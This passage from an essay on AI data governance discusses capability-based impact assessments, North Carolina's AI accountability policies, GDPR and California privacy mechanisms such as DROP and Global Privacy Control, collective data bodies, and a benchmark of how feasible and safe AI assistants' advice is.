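Harm can also build up slowly. Roemmich and colleagues give the example of algorithmic nudges that do little individually but weaken a person's ability to reflect on their life over months or years. Assessors can measure against a fixed threshold each time they return. But a company assesses only its own systems. If Marius worked through three apps and each narrowed his choices slightly, all three companies could truthfully report a small effect, even if together they left him with no tolerable way to earn a living.

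### Checking what developers take for granted

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, also use Nussbaum's list, but they start from the benefit a system is meant to provide and ask which conversion factors its developers assume people have. If those assumptions are wrong, the system may help only people who are already advantaged.

Their real example is an American health-risk algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It used health care spending to estimate how ill patients were, and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care, so the developers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access.

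To catch such assumptions, Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system.
2. Software searches this account for passages that involve conversion factors. The auditors choose the search terms.
3. Ethicists or social scientists in the company study those passages and work out whom the system might leave out.
4. They meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

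The paper illustrates the audit with an invented company that uses AI to choose diabetes patients for home-delivered meals. Its developers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would fail people without secure housing. They might also discard badly scanned medical records to save time, and so exclude patients from poorly served areas.

This audit and CA-CI would each find some problems that the other might miss. Auditors at the staffing agency would quickly see that the objection form assumes workers can read Dutch. They would be less likely to ask whether the agency should study private messages at all, because they begin with what the system is supposed to achieve, while CA-CI assessors would begin with the messages. The audit may also increase the demand for personal data. To learn which patients lack transport, housing or motivation, the meal company has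 to collect facts about their lives that it would not otherwise need, and this new data flow has its own risks.

Ratti and Graves want their method to guide developers beyond what the law requires, so they have less need for a precise threshold. They remark in passing that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear. This is a much bigger problem for CA-CI, because its verdicts depend on the threshold.

### Setting the threshold

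Roemmich and colleagues say that scheduling can damage predictable pay and work-life balance, among other things, but give no figures. The agency tells Marius on Friday about the following week's shifts. An assessor who thinks a decent life requires two days' notice of a shift would find that this just meets the standard, while one who thinks it requires two weeks would find a violation of dignity. Both could follow the framework faithfully, and it would not settle their disagreement.

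Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that any measure of capabilities must have several values, because people have different needs that can't be compared on a common scale. Some of the values can be descriptions instead of quantities. Lundgard wants a participatory and democratic process to choose the values, which would give the result more authority than a consultant's judgement. He is less sure that the public could, in practice, check such a measure as easily as an income figure.

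The AI Act doesn't give anyone the task of running such a process. The AI Office could add capability questions to its questionnaire for deployers, such as whether the people affected can actually use the complaint procedure, as well as whether one exists. But it is legally required to make compliance simpler, and deciding how much notice of a work shift human dignity requires would be complicated. If each company sets its own threshold, it can choose one it already meets.

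Thresholds can also conflict. Roemmich and colleagues presented an earlier version of the framework in Brussels in May 2025, with an American workplace example in which a data flow supported employees' bodily health but weakened affiliation. According to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), the presenters applied Nussbaum's rule against such trade-offs, particularly for people already close to the threshold.

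This rule stops an employer from using a wellness programme to excuse intrusive monitoring. It is less helpful when every option does serious harm. Night drivers might risk fatal crashes without fatigue monitoring, but face constant and humiliating surveillance with it. The obvious answer is a design that avoids both harms, such as an alarm that only the driver hears. If no such design works, both options fail under the rule, which doesn't rank them.

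### Companies that assess themselves

Both laws make the organisation that wants to use the system responsible for assessing it. To reach the harshest conclusion, the staffing agency would have to state in writing that it violates its workers' dignity, and then abandon a model it has paid for. It would find it much easier to conclude "high risk, but repairable", which requires only a list of planned improvements. Roemmich and colleagues mention independent oversight as a possible safeguard, but don't require an independent assessor.

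Article 27 doesn't require a regulator to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. However, the amended Act lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an outsider with a duty to ask questions can read the company's reasoning. Capability language could help such a reader ask how many workers had used the complaint procedure and what happened to them afterwards.

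The only evidence that the framework works comes from examples its authors chose. Most involve employers monitoring staff, where many readers will already suspect a problem. None of the worked examples shows a practice passing both tests, and the paper never gives the scheduling system an overall verdict. Readers therefore can't tell whether the framework separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones or whether every system would fail it.

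Roemmich and colleagues report no trial by independent assessors. In 2025 they listed empirical validation and a formal method for capability impact assessments as future work. The 2026 paper still calls for research on conversion factors, how stable the thresholds are, and whether organisations can use the framework. It suggests adapting questionnaires that researchers in health and human development already use to measure capabilities.

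In a simple first trial, several teams could separately assess the same twenty systems, including some that seem harmless, and compare their verdicts. Two teams that picked among the three verdicts at random would agree about a third of the time, so useful agreement would have to be well above that. The researchers could then show the systems to the people they affect. If all the teams approved the staffing agency's objection process but night-shift workers said that nobody dared to use it, the teams' agreement would be little evidence that the process worked.

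## Accountability tested by notice, challenge and correction

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) tests AI policy by whether a person wronged by an AI system can find out, complain and get the mistake corrected. This is easier for outsiders to check than a company's assessment of its own system, which requires the company to predict the harm and then admit to it. The title refers to two Sanskrit words for justice that Sen uses to distinguish good rules from good results.

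### Niti and nyaya

In *The Demands of Social Justice*, a lecture to India's parliament, Sen (2008) explained that niti mainly refers to well-ordered institutions and correct behaviour. Nyaya means realised justice, so it depends on how people actually live under those institutions. Early Indian legal theorists warned against "justice in the world of fish", where a big fish can freely eat a small one. For Sen, a society where the strong can treat the weak this way is unjust, however proper its institutions are.

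He also described state primary schools in eastern India. Researchers from a trust he had founded met many devoted teachers, but in other schools teachers often came late or not at all, especially where the pupils' families were very poor. The children there had an education in theory, but some were the first in their families to attend school and didn't know their rights well enough to protest.

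Realised justice also includes how a result comes about. In his book *The Idea of Justice*, Sen gives the example of a candidate who wants to win an election fairly, not just to win it. Similarly, if the staffing agency lost Marius's messages in a computer failure, the messages would stay out of its model, but he would have had no say. Being able to challenge a decision is therefore valuable partly for its own sake.

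### Four questions about any rule

It is hard to judge a new policy by nyaya, because nobody has lived under it yet. Gaikwad and colleagues keep nyaya as the standard but look for the mechanisms people would need to get justice, such as a notice that AI was involved or an office that handles complaints. They ask four questions about any law, order or plan:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
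3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

A government that records the people affected by its AI systems and the harm done to them has what Gaikwad and colleagues call procedural visibility. Those people may still have no way to respond. Under the framework, public contestability requires that they be able to learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and see it corrected.

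It also matters who can enforce a rule. Suppose a welfare office must tell claimants when it uses AI to assess them. If only the office's superiors can enforce this, the office has a duty, but a claimant who never gets a notice can do nothing. If she can demand the notice and take the office to a tribunal when it refuses, she has a right. Gaikwad and colleagues also check whether each rule is in force, since a plan can promise a complaints procedure years before anyone sets one up.

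### The study of North Carolina

Gaikwad and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried the test on their own state. They looked mainly at the state government's own use of AI, not at companies that train models. Governor Josh Stein created an AI Leadership Council in September 2025 to advise him and the state's agencies, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council* page. On 1 July 2026 the council released a roadmap with 17 goals. People from business, government, education and labour worked on the goals, according to the department's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026).

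The researchers interviewed nine council members, five before the release and four others after it. They also studied 49 documents from 19 states: 31 about North Carolina and one report from each of the other 18 states. Language models helped to sort passages by topic, but the researchers worked out for themselves which rules were binding. This is what they found for the state's own systems:

| Document | What it provides | Status on 8 September 2026 |
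|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework (August 2025) | Agencies must list their AI systems, monitor them and notify people who may be affected | In effect inside the government |
| Executive Order No. 24 (September 2025) | Agencies must set up AI oversight teams; the public can review high-risk uses | In effect |
| Roadmap (July 2026), on agencies generally | A channel for public feedback by December 2026; staff to handle serious concerns by December 2027 | Advisory |
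| Roadmap (July 2026), on welfare benefits | Disclosure of AI use by March 2027; a person makes the final decision | Advisory |

The rules that made AI systems visible to the state were in force, while those that would let people challenge or correct a decision were only recommendations. Notice came closest to being a right, because the framework orders agencies to notify people, but it states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the state. An agency that fails to send the notices has therefore broken an internal rule, but the people it should have notified have no claim.

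A benefits claimant in North Carolina can appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, whether or not AI was involved. But if she doesn't know about the AI, she has little reason to ask what it did.

The interviews help explain why visibility came first. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can let people sue. A list also fits in reports that agencies already write, while a complaints office with real power needs new staff and legal authority. One member said some commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity" from those who would have to fulfil them.

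North Carolina has one AI law that individuals can use directly. It lets people sue over realistic private images of themselves made with AI, and a court can order the images destroyed. Such cases have an obvious victim and a deliberate culprit, whereas a wrong benefits decision may have no such culprit, and the roadmap's recommendation on benefits doesn't mention a victim. Gaikwad and colleagues report this as a pattern but don't claim that it explains which remedies lawmakers choose.

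They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", meaning that lists and published plans may win public trust before anyone has a way to complain. Lawmakers might then think they have dealt with the problem. The study doesn't show that this has happened, but it can be checked against the roadmap's deadlines. It would be real progress if officials set up a feedback channel and stated who receives a concern and what that office can do about it. If they instead cite the roadmap as a reason to wait, the warning was probably right.

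The study examined only one state in depth and relied on a single report for each of the others, so its results can't show how the states compare. The researchers interviewed people who helped write the plan, but no residents who live with the systems. Most importantly, the test measures whether mechanisms exist, not what people achieve with them. An appeal would count as an answer to the third question whether it took a week or two years.

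### Trying the questions on an objection form

Gaikwad and colleagues didn't apply their questions to AI training by companies. The questions are general enough to extend to it, however, and the staffing agency's objection form is a useful case:

| Question | Answer for the agency's form |
|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Workers who use the app, but also anyone they mention in their messages, whom the form ignores |
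| What harm is tracked? | None; the agency doesn't check whether people who object get fewer shifts |
| Where can a person complain? | To the agency through the form, then to the data protection authority or a court |
| Who can correct it? | The agency can leave the messages out of future training; the authority or a court can order it to |

The form does much better than North Carolina's notice rule on the last two questions. Marius has a right of his own, the agency has to answer him, and someone outside the agency can overrule it. But he can't safely use the form, because it is in Dutch and his supervisor reads the answers. Testing only whether a complaint route exists would miss both obstacles.

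The question about harm comes closest to revealing the problem. If the agency compared workers' shifts before and after they objected, it might find that objecting costs them money. An inspector could ask for that comparison, since the form is already in use.

Ilse is worse off with the running club's photograph. The GDPR lets her complain to an authority that could act, but this isn't much use to her until she learns that a developer has the photograph.

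### Moving the burden to institutions

The law could stop relying on Marius to object, instead of making it easier for him to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove argues that lawmakers should "bring the collection and use of data under control" rather than try to give people control over their data. Americans can correct errors in their credit records, for example, but they have no say in how companies turn those records into a score, so their corrections can't fix an unfair scoring method.

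Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing data protection to the regulation of public utilities. Householders can complain about their tap water, but nobody expects them to test it. Yang and Yan would keep individual rights but place most of the responsibility on institutions that can shape and correct whole systems. They point out that data protection law had this aim early on, since it arose largely because governments had begun using computers to process data about entire populations.

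Sen (2008) provides a moral argument for this shift, although he wasn't writing about data. In a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, he holds that anyone with the power to reduce an injustice has a strong reason to do so, whether or not they gain from it. He cites the Buddha's example of a mother, who has responsibilities to her child because she can do things for it that it can't do for itself. The staffing agency could translate its form and take the supervisor out of the process for all its workers within days. Marius can at best protect his own messages, so on this view the agency should act first.

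But the agency may simply not want to. The case for institutional accountability therefore depends on whether anyone can make it act.

#### Regulators and audits

Yang and Yan want every country to have an independent data protection authority with enough money and technical expertise. They want it to be able to test a system from the outside without waiting for a complaint, and demand details of the training data and the model's weights. It could also penalise the executives responsible and order a company to reorganise a system that keeps breaking the law. Many countries have no such authority, and those that exist are often short of resources or powers. The Irish regulator's talks with AI companies suggest how much an authority can change before a product is released, at least when the companies cooperate.

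Audits could give regulators better evidence than a company's own impact assessment. Solove compares self-assessment to asking a fox how much danger the chickens are in, and thinks a substantial part of any audit must be independent. He is less sure who should see the results. If companies had to share their assessments, they would find it harder to do careless ones, but they might write them as publicity.

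An audit also needs consequences. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research that found New York City's bias audit rules established a procedure but left it to other mechanisms to fix any problems. This kind of audit improves visibility but doesn't give anyone a remedy.

#### Fines

Solove thinks fines rarely outweigh what a company can gain from a successful AI product. The GDPR's maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, which is €400 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If that company expected to earn an extra €500 million by training on data it has no right to use, it would come out €100 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the maximum. If it thought there was only a one-in-four chance of the full fine, the expected fine would be €100 million and the expected net gain €400 million.

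These figures are invented, and Solove doesn't measure how often real companies make this calculation. A company also has to consider its reputation, its legal costs and the risk that a regulator will stop the product. Still, the example shows why fines alone may not deter a company that expects a large enough reward. Penalties for individual executives might work better, because the company's profit wouldn't offset them.

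Fines also usually come after the company has benefited. Court action, such as the Irish regulator's against X, can limit the use of the data during a dispute.

#### Compensation

A person who suffers damage because of a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller. The damage can be financial or less tangible, such as distress. Compensation goes to the person harmed, whereas a fine goes to the state.

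Claims over AI training are difficult because the person has to show that the breach caused some damage. If the agency's model offers Marius fewer shifts, he might be able to show lost wages, but he would need evidence of how the model ranked him. Ilse would find it even harder to show what she lost when a developer copied her photograph. Yang and Yan describe similar problems in China, where courts have dismissed many data protection cases because the information wasn't private enough or the plaintiffs couldn't prove fault and causation.

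Small claims also cost too much to pursue separately. If an agency owed 300 workers €200 each, it would owe €60,000 in total, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover €200. Unless the workers can combine their claims, the agency will probably keep the money.

#### Orders to delete models

Solove uses the legal scholar Tiffany Li's term "algorithmic shadow" for what remains in a model after its developer deletes data used to train it. If a company only has to delete the data, it keeps most of the benefit and has little reason to obey the law next time.

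A regulator can remove that benefit by ordering the company to delete the model as well. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with improperly collected data. European data protection authorities have a similar power.

Li worries that such orders could ruin small companies and discourage new ones from starting. Solove doubts that any regulator would dare to use one against a company like OpenAI, whose models are worth billions. He also thinks it would be excessive to delete a whole system because it included one person's data without permission. He thinks deletion is appropriate when a company gathered most of the data improperly or the model causes considerable harm.

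By that standard, the staffing agency's model is a good candidate for deletion. If the training was unlawful, it was unlawful for almost all of the data, and the agency could go back to assigning shifts without the model. A chatbot that millions of people use is a harder case, because deletion would also hurt users who did nothing wrong. A regulator could set a deadline for replacing the model with one trained lawfully, which would take away much of the company's advantage without immediately cutting off its users. Neither order would work well if the developer had already published the weights, since it couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded.

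The remedy may therefore be weakest against the companies that affect the most people. Regulators have a better chance of stopping those companies before they train their models.

### What people lose if they can't start a case

Lawmakers could go further and leave enforcement entirely to institutions. Colorado came close when it replaced its AI law in May 2026. The new law gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce these protections. This is stronger than North Carolina's notice rule because someone outside the organisation can enforce it. But consumers can't sue under the law, even if the attorney general ignores their complaints.

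Institutions often fail to do what the rules require. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 US federal AI requirements, in which the reviewers could confirm from public records that agencies had carried out the requirement in fewer than 40% of cases. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing the evidence, but the people affected can't find out without a right to demand it.

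Governments can also withdraw duties that exist only in their own policies more easily than they can remove rights written into statute, though statutory rights take longer to create. In 2024, a federal memorandum required US agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept those for human oversight, appeals and lists of AI systems.

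Officials may also hear mostly from the companies they deal with. One member of North Carolina's council reported getting more feedback from vendors than from constituents, and another said "the big gap is the average North Carolinian". Complaints are one of the few ways people outside these conversations can tell officials what has gone wrong, and a regulator that received none would have to guess where to look for problems.

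Some harms are also too specific to one person for general supervision to repair. Even if an auditor found that ChatGPT rarely makes false accusations, the Norwegian man it called a murderer would still need his own case corrected. If the regulator fixed the problem without him, he would have had no chance to give his side, and Sen's idea of nyaya treats that chance as part of justice.

Private lawsuits still should not be the main means of enforcement. They favour people with money and time, and a court that decides one person's claim may never examine the whole system. Solove himself thinks the law must let individuals bring complaints but should not depend on them for most of its protection. That seems right, because a regulator can protect people who never complain but may overlook others, who then need a way to bring complaints themselves.

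The GDPR already combines the two to some extent, since people can complain to the authority or go straight to court. They can also take the authority to court if it tells them nothing about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. But the authority can meet that deadline with a progress report and still take much longer to decide, as the Norwegian man's long wait shows. A deadline for the decision would make the right to complain much more useful.

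Marius might prefer to send the authority an anonymous tip, since the authority can open an investigation on its own initiative. His supervisor would then have no complaint with Marius's name on it to hold against him. But if the authority did nothing, Marius would have no complaint on record and no refusal to challenge in court.

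## Defaults, agents and collective bodies that act for individuals

Besides anonymous tips, several mechanisms are meant to give people more control with less effort or risk. Some change what happens when a person does nothing, and others let someone with more skill, time or bargaining power act for that person.

### Protective defaults

A protective default keeps people's data out of AI training unless they opt in. They don't need to know that the setting exists, so the default can help even the smartphone beginners in Flanders who get confused when a button moves.

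Article 25 of the GDPR already requires data protection by default. Unless the person changes a setting, a controller may use only the data it needs for each specific purpose. But the controller chooses the purpose, so a company that says its purpose is to improve its models can argue that it needs users' chats.

Companies can also weaken a default by repeatedly asking users to change it. Suppose 300 users would rather keep their chats out of training, but the chatbot asks them to allow it every time they log in. If 60% eventually click yes to stop the requests, the default protects only 120 of them.

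California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), is considering rules that would make consent easier to withdraw. Anderson and McCulloh (2026), in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, a staff presentation to its board, recommend that businesses let people review and withdraw consent in a few steps, for example through a permanent privacy dashboard. They also want to narrow the exception in California law under which a business isn't selling data if the customer directed it to disclose that data. The customer's direction would count only if it covered who gets the data, for what purpose and for how long.

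A default does little about unequal power, because Marius would probably still agree if the agency asked him. It also doesn't apply to scraped data, such as Ilse's résumé.

### Browser signals

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that automatically sends a signal to every website a person visits, telling it not to sell or share their data. The person finds a browser or add-on that offers GPC and switches it on once on each device. Websites covered by California's privacy law must treat the signal as a legal request.

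Under CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), an opt-out signal covers the browser or device and any profile the business has linked to it, even one without a name. The signal covers the person's other data only if the business knows who they are. If Ilse lived in California and sent the signal from her laptop, a shop that didn't recognise her could still sell a record of what she bought in person. The shop may offer to extend the opt-out if she identifies herself, but it has to honour the signal even if she ignores the offer.

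From 1 January 2027, a state law will require browser developers to offer this function. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed naming GPC in its rules and requiring businesses to honour a signal before they deploy tracking tools. The order matters because a tracker can send data while the page is still loading. The public can comment until 20 January.

People who send the signal can't easily see whether a website obeys it. CalPrivacy has reached settlements with companies that ignored it, including the retailer Tractor Supply in 2025 and PlayOn Sports in 2026, but an ordinary visitor to their websites would probably not have noticed.

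The signal's main weakness for AI training is that it covers only the selling and sharing of data. "Selling" means passing data to another company for something of value, and "sharing" means passing it on for targeted advertising. A chatbot company that trains on its own users' chats does neither, so the signal does not stop it. The signal could stop a website from selling Ilse's messages to a developer, but someone who switches it on would be mostly wrong to assume they have refused AI training.

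### California's single deletion request

Data brokers collect and sell personal data about people who never gave it to them. On 1 January 2026, CalPrivacy opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one deletion request to every broker registered with the state. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) and its later answers to common questions describe the process:

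1. The person proves that they live in California, through a separate state system.
2. They enter details such as their name, email address and phone number. They can add others, such as their phone's advertising ID or their car's identification number.
3. DROP turns each detail into a hash, a scrambled code that always comes out the same for the same input.
4. Each broker downloads the hashes, scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
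5. If it finds one, it deletes the data it holds about that person, apart from exempt data. It repeats the process every 45 days, so the person doesn't have to ask again if the broker later collects new data.
6. It reports the result, which the person can look up with a code.

The form takes less than ten minutes. At 20 minutes per letter, writing to 650 brokers separately would take about 217 hours.

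PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported more than 242,000 sign-ups after eight weeks. The number reached 325,000 by July and 550,000 by October, and had passed 600,000 by 24 November, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. That is still only about 1.7% of California's roughly 35 million internet users. Under the older method, though, Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) found that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers hadn't received a single deletion request from a Californian in the period they last reported on.

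Only 30% of brokers began processing requests in the first week after the August deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By early October, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). By late November, the average was over 200 deletions per user.

These figures come from the brokers' own reports. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy app's blog, notes that a broker can truthfully report "record deleted" and still hold exempt data, data the person gave it directly, and backup copies. A count of deletions also doesn't show whether a broker held one phone number or a detailed profile. Independent audits start in 2028, and Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of reported deletions with the data the broker holds. In June, The Markup asked readers to help test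 whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026), which could provide outside evidence sooner.

The platform also can't reach brokers that never registered. In June 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* identified hundreds missing from state registries. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says some registered brokers give false information about themselves, and warns of a $200 fine for each day the error stays in the registry.

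Brokers must disclose whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year. A DROP request can therefore cut off one source of training data. It doesn't affect models that developers have already trained, or data they scraped themselves or got from their own users.

People still have to send separate requests to companies outside DROP. California businesses have been able to refuse to delete data they obtained from someone else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a new law ends this exception on 1 January 2027. The law also requires businesses that operate only online to accept requests through something like a web form, not just an email address.

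### Authorised agents

California also lets people appoint an authorised agent, a person or company that sends privacy requests for them and follows up to get replies. People have to find an agent, trust it with identifying details and sign a permission. Unlike DROP, which reaches only data brokers, an agent can also contact shops and chatbot providers.

Agents tend to have trouble with the companies that receive their requests. Anderson and McCulloh summarise more than 40 written comments, totalling over 375 pages, on the difficulties consumers and agents face. They recommend banning several practices, such as repeatedly testing whether the sender is human, making people fill in duplicate forms, and blocking or slowing messages from an email address without good reason. An agent that sends requests for thousands of people from one address would be especially easy to block.

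Companies have a good reason to check some requests, because a thief could pose as an agent to get a copy of someone's data. That reason is much weaker for opt-outs, since a fraudulent one does little harm. CalPrivacy (2026) announced in August that LocateSmarter, a data broker in Iowa, must pay $116,490, partly because it had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out.

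Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws. The finding isn't specific to agents, but if an agent sent a client's requests to 300 brokers, 100 would fail at the same rate. The agent could complain to the regulator about all 100, which few clients would do alone.

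### Non-profits that complain and sue

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can sign a mandate for a non-profit organisation, such as noyb, to represent them. The organisation must work in the public interest and be active in data protection. It can complain to a data protection authority or go to court on the person's behalf, and can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it.

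EU countries may also let these organisations act without a mandate from anyone. They can't claim compensation this way, but the option would suit Marius, because a non-profit could challenge the staffing agency's training without naming him. He would only need to tell the non-profit about the form, or a union official could do that for him.

Article 80 doesn't create or fund any organisations. An organisation with a few lawyers has to turn down most cases, and a complaint about a small staffing agency is unlikely to be its priority. The mandate gives people legal expertise without the cost of a lawyer, but it can't make an authority decide faster, as the Norwegian man's case shows.

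### Data trusts and other intermediaries

A data trust would make decisions for people as well as handle their paperwork. In 2019, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their data rights under a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interests, with many trusts offering different policies. Ilse might join one that allows medical research but refuses advertising, and the trustee would negotiate with developers, send objections and check the replies. She would have to choose a trust once, and perhaps review her choice every few years.

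Pooling could also give members bargaining power. A developer loses almost nothing if Ilse withdraws her chats, but it might change its terms to keep those of 100,000 people. A trust needs many members to get this power, and attracting them is hard before it has any.

Few people have joined a data trust, and most trusts and data cooperatives have remained pilots or small organisations. The EU's Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. It bars data intermediaries from using the data they handle for their own purposes, and it offers official recognition to organisations through which people donate data for the public good. By late 2025 only a handful had gained this recognition. DROP attracted more than 18,000 requests in its first two days, probably because it offers a clear result for a few minutes' work, while a trust asks people to choose a policy and offers benefits that are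 harder to see.

An intermediary may also come to serve whoever pays for it. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) proposes a commons that would govern the data, computers and models used for AI. Companies and governments could contribute money and equipment, but would get no extra votes or claim on any surplus in return. The paper argues that this defeats formal capture, where a funder buys control. A dominant supplier could still get its way by threatening to withdraw. The commons needs alternative suppliers to resist such threats, which the paper acknowledges may be impossible for advanced chips at present.

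The commons would also bind only those who choose to join it, and the staffing agency has no reason to join an organisation that would limit its use of workers' messages.

### Data about several people

Every arrangement described so far depends on data belonging to one person who can decide about it or appoint someone to decide. Genetic data is the clearest exception. If a test shows that someone carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, the chance that their full sister carries it rises from very roughly one in 10,000 to about one in two, even though she has disclosed nothing. In 2018, police in California traced the serial murderer known as the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose DNA profiles were on a genealogy website, although he had never uploaded his own.

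Correspondence raises the same problem, as with the sister's letters in Ilse's mailbox. Suppose the sister writes privately to 30 people, and each has a 10% chance of having connected an assistant to their mailbox. If their choices are independent, the chance that no assistant reads her letters is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. She could keep assistants from reading her letters only by questioning everyone she writes to or by no longer writing. The Irish regulator's agreement with companies not to train on such messages protects her better than any setting of her own could.

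Even a DROP request can involve data about several people. If a phone number matches more than one person in a broker's records, as a family's landline might, the broker may keep the data but can no longer sell or share it. This is a sensible compromise, because deleting everything could remove a relative's record against their wishes.

### Collective rights and the outvoted member

Some scholars conclude that groups should have rights over data in addition to their members' individual rights. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies value data largely because it lets them apply what they learn from some people to others like them. Data use therefore affects many people besides those who supplied the data, so she would give democratic institutions a role in deciding which uses are legitimate.

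Dutch law already requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an elected works council. A company needs the council's consent before it adopts rules on staff data or a system for monitoring staff. If the council refuses, the employer can go ahead only with a court's permission. The council at Marius's agency could therefore stop the training for everyone, and the supervisor would have no list of who had objected. But temporary night workers may have little influence on a council, particularly if they don't speak its language.

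The main objection is that a group can override its members. Suppose the agency offers its 300 workers a small pay rise in return for using their messages to train AI, and they accept by 180 votes to 120. The 120 now face a decision they opposed, made by colleagues instead of a company. Some of them may have more at stake than the majority, for example because they told the agency about an illness. On Nussbaum's theory, the pay rise can't justify pushing even one of them below the threshold.

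Lawmakers could let a group refuse on behalf of all its members but agree only for those who voted yes. That would protect the 120, but a collective refusal can also override members' wishes. Patients with a rare disease may badly want developers to use their records, and a cautious majority in a patients' association could prevent it.

Garrido Merchán wants people's consent to any authority over them to be ongoing and revocable, which favours associations they can leave. But leaving doesn't change a model already trained on their data, and the paper lists this problem among the main objections to its proposal.

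It therefore seems reasonable for the kind of data to determine who decides about it. Ilse can decide alone about most of her chats. A works council is better placed to decide about a monitoring system that affects all staff, as long as each worker keeps the right to object. For letters and genetic data, where the people affected can't all meet or vote, a legal limit on use may be the only workable protection.

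### Can AI assistants supply the missing skill?

A chatbot could translate the agency's form into Romanian, explain Article 21 and draft the objection in a minute. An agent could send the same request to 50 companies and remind Ilse when replies are due. These tools would remove much of the work that makes data rights hard to use.

But the advice also has to suit the person's circumstances. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether it does, using 400 scenarios set in more than 80 regions. The researchers took real conditions from reports by United Nations agencies and human rights groups, and wrote messages that people living under those conditions might send. The messages never state the main obstacle outright. In one scenario, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency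 visa would be useless.

The test follows Sen in labelling each obstacle as a social, environmental or personal conversion factor. Another AI model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the model understood the situation and whether the person could do what it recommended. All 15 scored lower on feasible advice than on understanding, by 24% on average. The gap was 17% for proprietary models and 30% for those with downloadable weights. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for feasible advice, a gap of 5%.

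Stronger models had smaller gaps, so impractical advice may become less of a problem. Unsafe advice seems more likely to persist. No model averaged above 3.1 out of 5 for safety, and most did worst on social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 2.68 on social harm, although it scored 4.76 on tone. The better a model did overall, the more its tone score exceeded its safety score, so a kind and confident answer isn't a sign that the advice is safe to follow.

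*HearsayBench* does not test data rights specifically. Only three of its scenarios concern skill and literacy, and about 11% are set in Europe or other high-income regions. All messages are in English. The main scores come from a single AI judge, though it agreed well with people from the regions on a sample of answers. Residents checked half of the scenarios and recognised the situation in 94.5% of those.

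The results still suggest that an assistant could give Marius incomplete advice. If he asks how to keep his messages out of the agency's model, it may correctly tell him to send the form. But it won't suggest objecting together with his colleagues or going to the works council unless it infers that the supervisor might punish him. Researchers could test this directly by giving models his question without mentioning the supervisor and checking whether they ask who reads the form.

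Using an assistant also creates new personal data. Marius would tell an AI company about a dispute with his employer, and the company may train on the conversation by default. An agent that handles Ilse's requests needs access to her mailbox, which again exposes her sister's letters.

### Which obstacles each device removes

Sen's conversion factors give a common way to compare the devices, because each one removes some obstacles and leaves others:

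| Device | What the person still does | Obstacles it removes | Obstacles it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective default | Nothing | Personal: knowledge, language, time | Social: pressure to switch it off |
| Browser signal | Turns it on for each device | Personal: time | Personal: knowing that it exists |
| DROP | Fills in one form | Personal: time, legal knowledge. Environmental: the number of brokers | Personal: digital skills. Environmental: unregistered brokers |
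| Authorised agent | Chooses and authorises it | Personal: writing and chasing letters | Social: companies that stall |
| Non-profit under Article 80 | Signs a mandate, or nothing in some countries | Personal: legal skill, money. Social: facing the company alone | Environmental: few organisations, slow authorities |
| Data trust | Chooses and joins one | Personal: judging each use. Social: weak bargaining power | Environmental: few trusts to join |
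| Works council | Votes | Personal: legal skill, time. Social: fear of standing out | Social: being outvoted |
| AI assistant | Asks, and checks the advice | Personal: language, drafting | Social: other people's power, which the assistant may misjudge |

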